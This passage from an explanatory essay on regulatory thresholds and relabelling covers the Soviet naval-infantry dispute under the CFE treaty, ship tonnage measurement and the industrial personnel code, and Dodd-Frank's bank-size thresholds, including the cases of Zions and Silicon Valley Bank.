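| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 | – | – | – |

Naval infantry are marines, and the Strategic Rocket Forces operated the Soviet Union's land-based nuclear missiles. Lower limits also applied in particular regions, to stop a country from massing its permitted tanks near a border.

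The Soviet Union cut its tanks, artillery and armoured vehicles in the treaty's area west of the Urals from about 142,000 in July 1988 to 64,000 at the signing. It moved much of the removed equipment to stockpiles farther east. The British government told Parliament that these transfers were not illegal but created a potentially threatening reserve just outside the area, according to Hansard (1991).

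### Three divisions under naval command

At the signing, all 22 countries exchanged figures for their forces. The Soviet figures left out more than 6,000 items that the United States believed should count. The omitted items included the equipment of three motorised rifle divisions that the Soviet military had moved from the army to the coastal defence forces and naval infantry.

The negotiators had agreed at the outset to exclude naval forces, which gave Moscow grounds to argue that the disputed equipment was exempt. In December 1990 Defence Minister Dmitriy Yazov told the American negotiator, James Woolsey, that the equipment might belong in a future naval treaty but did not count under this one. Woolsey replied that the United States would accept this "over my dead body", according to an account published by the Federation of American Scientists.

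The Western reading fits the treaty much better. The treaty's counting rule covers all tanks, artillery and other listed equipment on land in the area, with specific exceptions, and none of these exempts equipment because it is under naval command. A marine unit's tanks therefore counted when they were on land, whether they had come ashore or had always been there. The other 21 signatories, including the Soviet Union's allies, rejected the Soviet claim.

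In February 1991 the Soviet Union submitted corrected figures that counted some of the missing items, including tanks and artillery held by internal security forces, but still left out almost 5,500. The same day, Secretary of State James Baker announced that President George H. W. Bush would not send the treaty to the Senate. Baker told the Soviet foreign minister in March that 22 countries had signed the treaty "and only one has changed the rules".

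The naval infantry and coastal defence units accounted for 3,738 of the disputed items. Their 933 tanks equalled about 7 per cent of the 13,150 that the Soviet Union had declared as its maximum. Exempting them would have given Moscow a modest military advantage overall, though a larger one if it had concentrated the tanks in a region with a low limit. The precedent mattered more, because if the Soviet Union could remove these three divisions from the total by moving them to a different command, it could do the same with others.

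### The statement of June 1991

In May President Mikhail Gorbachev sent General Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, to Washington with orders not to return without a solution, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*. The assignment was difficult because the General Staff strongly opposed counting the equipment. Moiseyev and the Americans agreed on the main terms, and the Soviet Union announced them at a special conference in Vienna on 14 June.

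The Soviet Union kept the units under naval command but promised to make room for them under its existing limits. Its overall maximum of 13,150 tanks would now include the naval ones. If it kept all 933, its other forces could have:

13,150 − 933 = 12,217 tanks

It also promised to remove 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces from the area, beyond the cuts it already had to make. It could carry out about half of the required destruction east of the Urals. American lawyers noticed that half of 933 tanks was 466.5. The Soviet negotiators thought it absurd to destroy half a tank and agreed to round up.

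Some of the promised cuts involved reclassifying vehicles rather than destroying them. Soviet engineers could take 753 armoured personnel carriers outside the limits by replacing the seats on one side with welded ammunition racks. The modified vehicles could no longer carry a full squad, so their capability did fall, but the modification was much easier to reverse than destruction.

The Strategic Rocket Forces kept 1,701 armoured personnel carriers outside the treaty's total, on the grounds that the vehicles were used for internal security. The Soviet Union promised not to exceed that number or to give these forces other equipment covered by the treaty. The Americans found the exemption easier to accept because they worried about the safety of Soviet nuclear weapons if the country became unstable.

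Under the statement's most useful sentence, all other land-based equipment of the listed types would count "irrespective of assignment" unless a specific exception covered it. The other signatories accepted the statement the same day, and it became legally binding when the treaty entered into force.

Neither side had to admit it had misread the original text. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, an American government document, explains that the drafters invented the phrase "in the Treaty-limited categories" to avoid deciding whether the treaty itself limited the naval equipment. Hansard recorded in July that the British government was satisfied the Soviet Union would comply "in practice". Several European governments nevertheless complained that the two superpowers had settled a dispute that concerned all 22 countries.

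### Purpose and ownership in the two sets of rules

The table compares what the agreements said about the two kinds of relabelling.

| | Change of purpose | Change of owner or command |
|---|---|---|
| Test treaties of 1974 and 1976 | Same 150-kiloton limit for weapon tests and peaceful explosions | No effect, because each country was responsible for explosions anywhere under its control |
| Forces treaty of 1990 | Exceptions for uses such as research, museums and export | Limited exception for internal security forces; no mention of naval infantry |
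| Soviet statement of 1991 | No new general exceptions | Land-based equipment counts whoever commands it, apart from stated exceptions |

Because the limit was the same for both purposes, a government had little reason to misdescribe a large nuclear test. This approach works best when an activity is about equally dangerous whatever its purpose. It would have made less sense for the forces treaty, which would have had to count a tank in a museum the same as one ready for war.

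The drafters of the 1990 treaty also considered changes of owner, though not the one that caused the dispute. Each country could exclude from its total up to 1,000 infantry fighting vehicles held by internal security forces. It also had to notify the others if it moved equipment to any organisation outside its conventional armed forces. These limits made the exception narrower than the one for law enforcement vessels on the Great Lakes, which has no maximum number.

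Clearer wording on naval units might have prevented the quarrel, but it wasn't enough to resolve it. Western governments had leverage because they hadn't yet ratified the treaty, which the Soviet Union wanted. If the transfer had come to light several years later, those governments would have had to choose between tolerating it and giving up limits and inspections that were already working.

### Suspension and withdrawal

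Bush sent the treaty to the Senate in July 1991, and it took full effect in November 1992. By then the Soviet Union had dissolved, and its successor states in the treaty area had divided its allowance among themselves. In 1999 the members agreed on a revised treaty that replaced the alliance totals with national and territorial limits. NATO governments refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova, and it never entered into force.

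Russia called an emergency conference in Vienna in June 2007, but the members did not agree, as the Hudson Institute's *Extraordinary Conference Fails to Achieve Agreement on CFE Treaty Dispute* reported. On 14 July Russia announced that it would suspend its obligations after 150 days, according to Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* (2023). The treaty required 150 days' notice to withdraw but had no procedure for suspension. In December Russia stopped sharing data and accepting inspections, though it formally remained a member.

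The 1991 statement could not resolve this dispute. The earlier dispute was about which tanks to count, and the two sides could settle it by destroying other tanks. In 2007 Russia objected to NATO's expansion and to limits on where it could put forces on its own territory, while NATO objected to Russian troops in other countries. Russia formally withdrew in November 2023, during its full-scale war in Ukraine, and NATO's members announced that they would suspend the treaty.

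## Size thresholds in shipping and banking

The ceilings on weapons applied to a handful of governments, but the numerical thresholds in shipping and banking law apply to thousands of owners and firms. Most of these thresholds allow an owner to build a bigger ship or a bank to take on more assets, but impose stricter rules once they cross the number. Owners and banks therefore have a reason to stay just below it or to change what counts towards it.

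### Measuring a ship by its volume

Under the naval treaties, a warship's tonnage was its weight. A merchant ship's gross tonnage depends on its enclosed volume, which stays the same when the crew loads cargo or burns fuel. Volume also gives a rough idea of how much business a ship can do. Gross tonnage is the basis for crew sizes, safety rules and registration fees, according to *International Convention on Tonnage Measurement of Ships*, published by the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping.

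Countries once had their own ways of measuring it. LegaCarta's *International Convention on Tonnage Measurements of Ships, 1969 (TONNAGE 1969)* traces them all to a method that George Moorsom of the British Board of Trade devised in 1854, but by the 1960s they differed considerably. A convention signed in 1969, which took effect in 1982, introduced a single formula. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Convention Measurement System* gives it in full:

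gross tonnage = K × V, where K = 0.2 + 0.02 × log V

V is the volume of all the ship's enclosed spaces in cubic metres, and the logarithm is to base 10. A ship with a V of 1,000 has a gross tonnage of 260, and one with a V of 10,000 has a gross tonnage of 2,800. Cabins, engine rooms and empty holds all count equally, so an owner can't lower the figure by renaming a room. If alterations would raise a ship's tonnage, its government must cancel the old certificate, under Article 10 of the *International Convention on Tonnage Measurement of Ships, 1969* (1969).

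Many rules for cargo ships in the main safety treaty, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), begin at a gross tonnage of 500. A ship of that tonnage has an enclosed volume of about 1,880 cubic metres, roughly that of a building 20 metres long, 10 metres wide and three storeys high. Designers still aim to stay just below this threshold, and builders of large yachts often advertise a gross tonnage of 499. But a yacht of 499 is now slightly smaller than one of 500, which was not always true under older measurement systems.

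### One ferry, two tonnages

The United States uses the international system but has kept an older one, as the U.S. Coast Guard's *Tonnage Interpretations for GMDSS Application* explains. The older system measures ships in register tons of 100 cubic feet (about 2.8 cubic metres) and leaves out many enclosed spaces.

The Alaska state ferry *Columbia* has a gross tonnage of 13,009 under the international system and 3,946 under the American one. The first figure implies about 44,400 cubic metres of enclosed space and the second about 11,200. The two systems measure a hull in slightly different ways, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that about three-quarters of the ferry's volume doesn't count under the older American rules.

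Some of the exemptions depend on what a space is for. Lounges, dining rooms and cabins reserved for passengers don't count if they are high enough in the ship, according to the eCFR, the government's online copy of its regulations. A room loses this exemption if the crew also uses it.

Other exemptions depend on a legal fiction. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a covered space below the top deck can count as "open to the weather" if the deck above it has an opening at least four feet long and at least half as wide as the ship at that point.

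Marine News (2014) reported a claim that a single well-placed "tonnage opening" could exempt a whole level of a passenger vessel's superstructure from the tonnage measurement. The opening doesn't make the vessel smaller or safer. Designers can also reduce measured tonnage by fitting unusually deep frames, the ribs that support the hull, because the older system measures only the space enclosed by the frames.

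The Coast Guard acknowledged in the Federal Register (1998) that these methods let ever larger vessels stay below the same thresholds, and that they often made vessels less safe, less efficient and more expensive to build and maintain. A threshold meant to impose stricter safety rules on large vessels was therefore encouraging owners to build worse ones. According to MarineLink, customers came to expect that a shipyard could get their vessel under 100 tons, whatever its real size. US passenger vessels below that figure face lighter safety rules.

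Replacing the old measurement would be difficult. If Congress kept the 100-ton limit but switched to the international formula, many existing vessels would exceed it without any physical change. If Congress raised the limit to spare them, new vessels could be built up to the higher limit. IMO's members faced a similar problem in 1969. They tried to keep the new tonnages close to the old ones, and they let existing ships keep their old figures for 12 years. The United States has let many owners choose between the two systems for much longer.

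### The thirteenth passenger

SOLAS treats any ship carrying more than 12 passengers as a passenger ship, which must meet much stricter rules on construction, fire safety and lifeboats. A passenger is anyone over the age of one who is not the master, a member of the crew or someone else working on the ship's business.

This definition caused trouble for companies building offshore wind farms. A technician travelling to repair a turbine is neither working on the ship's business nor an ordinary passenger, so a vessel that carried 13 technicians could count as a passenger ship. The special rules for scientists, cable layers and others who work aboard a ship without belonging to its crew were voluntary, and they didn't quite fit people who worked elsewhere. In 2016 IMO adopted voluntary recommendations as a stopgap, according to IMCA's *IMO resolution for the carriage of industrial personnel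 on board vessels*.

The permanent solution was a new category, "industrial personnel", which IMO's *Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (2022) define as people whom a ship transports or accommodates for offshore industrial work on other ships or structures. The amendments took effect on 1 July 2024 and state that such people "shall not be treated or considered as passengers".

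The table shows how the count works for a conventional cargo ship of at least 500 gross tonnage, built since that date and sailing internationally. It follows the interpretation in the British government's guidance, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Application of the industrial personnel code and the special purpose ships code* (2025).

| People on board besides the crew | Legal result |
|---|---|
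| 12 passengers | Ordinary cargo ship |
| 13 passengers | Passenger ship |
| 12 technicians | Ordinary cargo ship |
| 13 technicians | Cargo ship under the new code |
| 1 technician and 12 passengers | Cargo ship under the new code |
| 40 technicians and 13 passengers | Passenger ship |

The fifth row shows that a shipowner can't avoid the code by dividing people among categories, because the law adds them together. The last row shows that the old limit on passengers remains. A person's category also depends on the destination. The British guidance excludes ships that serve facilities on offshore islands, so 13 technicians count as industrial personnel on their way to a turbine fixed to the seabed, but as passengers on their way to the same kind of turbine on an island.

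### What the new label requires

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Ships Carrying Industrial Personnel (IP Code)* (2022) has rules for the technicians as well as the ship. Technicians must be at least 16, medically fit and able to understand the crew's instructions. They must be trained in fire safety, boarding a survival craft and entering the water from a height, and the master must have proof of this training before carrying them. They also learn the ship's layout and how to transfer safely to a turbine or another vessel.

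This training is the main reason to treat technicians differently. A passenger ship must protect children and people who have never worn a lifejacket, whereas everyone in the new category should know what to do in an emergency. A port inspector can check the papers, which makes the label harder to misuse than one that depends only on the owner's description of the voyage.

The requirements for the ship increase with the number of people on board. One of them concerns the ship's ability to survive flooding. Designers estimate the chance that the ship would survive damage in different places and combine the results into an index between 0 and 1. For a passenger ship, the code uses this minimum:

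required index = 1 − 5,000 ÷ (L + 2.5N + 15,225)

L is the ship's length in metres and N is the number of people on board, counting anyone without a lifeboat place twice. A ship carrying up to 60 people under the code needs 80 per cent of this index, and one carrying more than 240 needs all of it, with the percentage rising steadily in between. The table assumes a ship 80 metres long with lifeboat places for everyone.

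| People on board, including crew | Required index | Fire safety rules | Life-saving rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.54 | Cargo ship | Cargo ship |
| 150 | 0.61 | Mostly those for a small passenger ship | Passenger ship |
| 241 | 0.69 | Larger passenger ship | Passenger ship |

On the sliding scale, each additional person raises the required index by less than 0.001, so an owner has little reason to stop at a particular number. The fire and life-saving rules still change abruptly at 61 people. But the thresholds at 60 and 240 apply to the total number of people aboard, so calling a technician a crew member doesn't affect whether a ship crosses them.

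The code also caps the number of people some vessels may carry. High-speed cargo craft may not carry more than 60 people in total. Ships carrying technicians together with toxic or highly flammable liquids in bulk have the same limit.

If a government had already authorised a ship to carry more than 12 industrial personnel, the owner has to meet the new rules on training, transfers, life-saving equipment and dangerous goods, but doesn't have to rebuild the ship to the full standard. The United Kingdom's 2025 regulations go further than IMO's rules by also covering most ships below 500 gross tonnage and ships on domestic voyages, though owners of small ships can apply for individual exemptions.

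DNV's *IMO IP Code* describes the new rules as intentionally filling the gap between cargo ships and passenger ships. They weaken the 12-passenger rule, since a ship can now carry 40 technicians without meeting every passenger-ship standard. But IMO replaced the lost protection with other duties, whereas the Coast Guard's exemption on the Great Lakes added few conditions. The code has not been in use long enough to show clearly whether the new duties protect people equally well.

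### A bank can check out but not leave

In 2010 the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the 2008 financial crisis. The act required the Federal Reserve to apply stricter standards to bank holding companies (companies that own banks) with at least $50 billion in assets. These standards included tests of whether a company could survive a severe recession, requirements to hold cash or assets it could sell quickly, and plans for closing it down in an orderly way.

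The threshold applied to the holding company, not the bank itself. The ABA Banking Journal notes that a bank of the same size that had never had a holding company wasn't designated. This gave large firms an obvious way to avoid the designation, particularly investment banks such as Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which had become bank holding companies during the crisis. They could take public money while the crisis lasted and give up their holding company status afterwards.

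Congress anticipated this in section 117 of the act. The section covers any bank holding company that had at least $50 billion in assets on 1 January 2010 and had received money from the government's main bank rescue programme. If such a company stops being a bank holding company, the Federal Reserve continues to supervise it as though regulators had designated it a danger to the financial system. The rule also applies to any successor company. According to American Banker's *FSOC removes Zions' systemic risk label*, bankers called it the "Hotel California" provision, after the Eagles song about a hotel that guests can never leave.

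The fixed date makes section 117 unusually hard to avoid. A company can't escape by repaying the rescue money, or by shrinking, because its size in 2010 doesn't change. The American revenue tests for AI developers aren't tied to a fixed date, so Larkmoor loses its heavier duties when Castellan sells it.

A rule that applies to a company permanently can outlast its purpose, so Congress let companies appeal to the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary. The council can release a company from the rule if at least two-thirds of its members, including the chair, agree.

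### How Zions got out

Zions Bancorporation, a holding company in Salt Lake City, had about $51 billion in assets on the test date, 2 per cent above the threshold. It had also received $1.4 billion in rescue money, which it repaid in 2012. By the end of 2017 it had $66 billion in assets, 99.7 per cent of them in its single bank, ZB.

In November 2017 Zions announced it would merge its holding company into its bank. Shareholders would own the bank directly, and the loans, deposits and branches would barely change. Zions said the merger would end duplicate regulation and leave the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, as its main federal regulator, according to The Enterprise's *Zions no longer deemed too big to fail*.

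Without a successful appeal, section 117 would have applied after the merger. ZB had never been a holding company, so a lawyer could have argued that it couldn't "cease" to be one. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (2018) rejected that reading because any company could then merge into a subsidiary in the same way, "rendering section 117 meaningless". The Council then considered whether ZB was dangerous enough to need the extra supervision.

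It looked at three ways in which a failing bank could damage the rest of the financial system:

- **Losses to others.** Other financial firms had lent little to Zions, and insurance protected many of its depositors.
- **Forced sales.** If Zions had to sell its assets quickly, the effect on prices and on other banks would probably be small.
- **Lost services.** Zions had a large share of deposits in some states, but customers elsewhere hardly depended on it, and it played a minimal role in payments between banks.

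Zions also ranked last among the 40 institutions that reported data on their importance to the financial system, with a score of 4 compared with 467 for JPMorgan Chase. It had no foreign operations, and the Comptroller's office had ten examiners assigned to it. The Council admitted that the bank's collapse would be one of the largest bank failures in American history, but didn't think it would threaten the country's financial stability.

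On 12 September 2018 the Council released ZB, on condition that the merger went ahead within 90 days. The merger took effect at the end of that month. This seems a good result for a rule against relabelling, because changing the company's legal form didn't free it automatically. The regulators released it only after examining the business.

By then, Congress had raised the general threshold to $250 billion, in May 2018, so Zions could have escaped the stricter standards simply by keeping its holding company. But Congress left the $50 billion test in section 117 unchanged. Morgan Lewis' *Thanks to Dodd-Frank* (2018) explains that, without the Council's decision, Zions would have brought the designation back by simplifying its structure, a counterintuitive result.

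### Banks just below the line

Zions had complained about the $50 billion threshold for years. Its chief executive, Harris Simmons, who had an interest in giving a high estimate, told Congress in 2015 that crossing it had cost hundreds of millions of dollars in technology and outside services and had required nearly 500 more staff.

Economists can check such claims by looking at banks that avoid the rules. Without a threshold, the number of banks should fall fairly smoothly as size increases. If unusually many banks are just below $50 billion and unusually few are just above it, some have probably held back their growth. Economists can also use the size of the distortion to estimate roughly what the rules cost.

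Suppose a bank would naturally grow to $52 billion but stops at $49.9 billion, and that it earns a yearly profit of 0.5 per cent on additional assets. By stopping, it gives up:

$2.1 billion × 0.005 = $10.5 million a year

The bank must therefore expect the rules to cost it at least $10.5 million a year. If a bank on course to reach $60 billion crosses the threshold, it presumably expects the rules to cost less than the roughly $50 million it would have given up by staying below it.

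*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (2023), by Alvero, Ando and Xiao, found that American banks had clustered below the Dodd-Frank thresholds and used that distortion to estimate the cost of regulation. The estimated cost was substantial, but significantly lower than banks' own estimates. In a 2018 paper, Bouwman, Hu and Johnson found that banks approaching the act's $10 billion and $50 billion thresholds slowed their growth after it passed.

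New York Community Bancorp, for example, spent years selling loans and limiting its growth to stay under the threshold, and finished 2017 with about $49 billion in assets. In 2015 it had tried to cross the threshold in one step by agreeing to buy Astoria Financial, another New York lender. The combined company would have had about $64 billion in assets and could have spread the cost of the stricter rules over many more loans. The two companies abandoned the deal in 2016.

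Clustering below a threshold can mean that the threshold is working. If lawmakers want banks to stay small, a bank that stops growing at $49 billion is doing what they hoped. But Dodd-Frank was meant to make large banks safer, and a bank can stay below $50 billion while taking greater risks with the assets it has. The tonnage openings in American ships were a worse failure, because they let a vessel avoid the rules without being any smaller.

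### The higher threshold and Silicon Valley Bank

The 2018 law kept some of the stricter standards for banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets, and let the Federal Reserve apply any of the others to a bank in that range if the risks justified it. In 2019 the Federal Reserve sorted large banks into categories and gave most banks in this range considerably lighter requirements.

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, was among the banks that benefited from the higher threshold. Its chief executive, Greg Becker, had asked Congress in 2015 to raise the threshold from $50 billion. The bank's parent company had about $57 billion in assets at the end of 2018, and would have come under the stricter standards if the old threshold had remained. By the end of 2022 the bank had about $209 billion in assets.

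Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling some of them. The next day customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits, and on 10 March regulators closed the bank.

Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review that April. He blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that the looser rules and less assertive supervision had made the bank's problems harder to deal with. One of the rules the bank had escaped would have required it to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to cover 30 days of heavy withdrawals. He estimated that the bank would have been about 9 per cent short in December 2022, and further short by February.

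Defenders of the changes, including Barr's predecessor Randal Quarles, replied that the old rules wouldn't have saved the bank. Supervisors had already found many of its weaknesses and could have acted under the powers they still had. The official stress tests of the time used crisis scenarios in which interest rates fell, so they probably wouldn't have revealed the bank's main problem. A reserve designed for 30 days of withdrawals might also have done little for a bank that lost a quarter of its deposits in one day.

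Both sides have a reasonable case, but they are partly answering different questions. The old rules probably could not have stopped the run once it had begun. They might have made it less likely by forcing the bank to correct the shortage earlier and giving supervisors a clear breach to act on, though nobody can show that this would have been enough to prevent it.

The failure is stronger evidence about the threshold itself. On 12 March the government guaranteed all of the bank's deposits, including those above the normal insurance limit, because it feared the panic would spread. To do this, officials had to find that the failure threatened the whole financial system, although the bank was more than $40 billion below the new threshold.

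More than 90 per cent of the bank's deposits had been above the insurance limit, which gave customers a strong reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. Total assets don't measure this risk. When the Oversight Council released Zions five years earlier, it noted that its model of forced sales did not account for how quickly uninsured depositors might withdraw their money.
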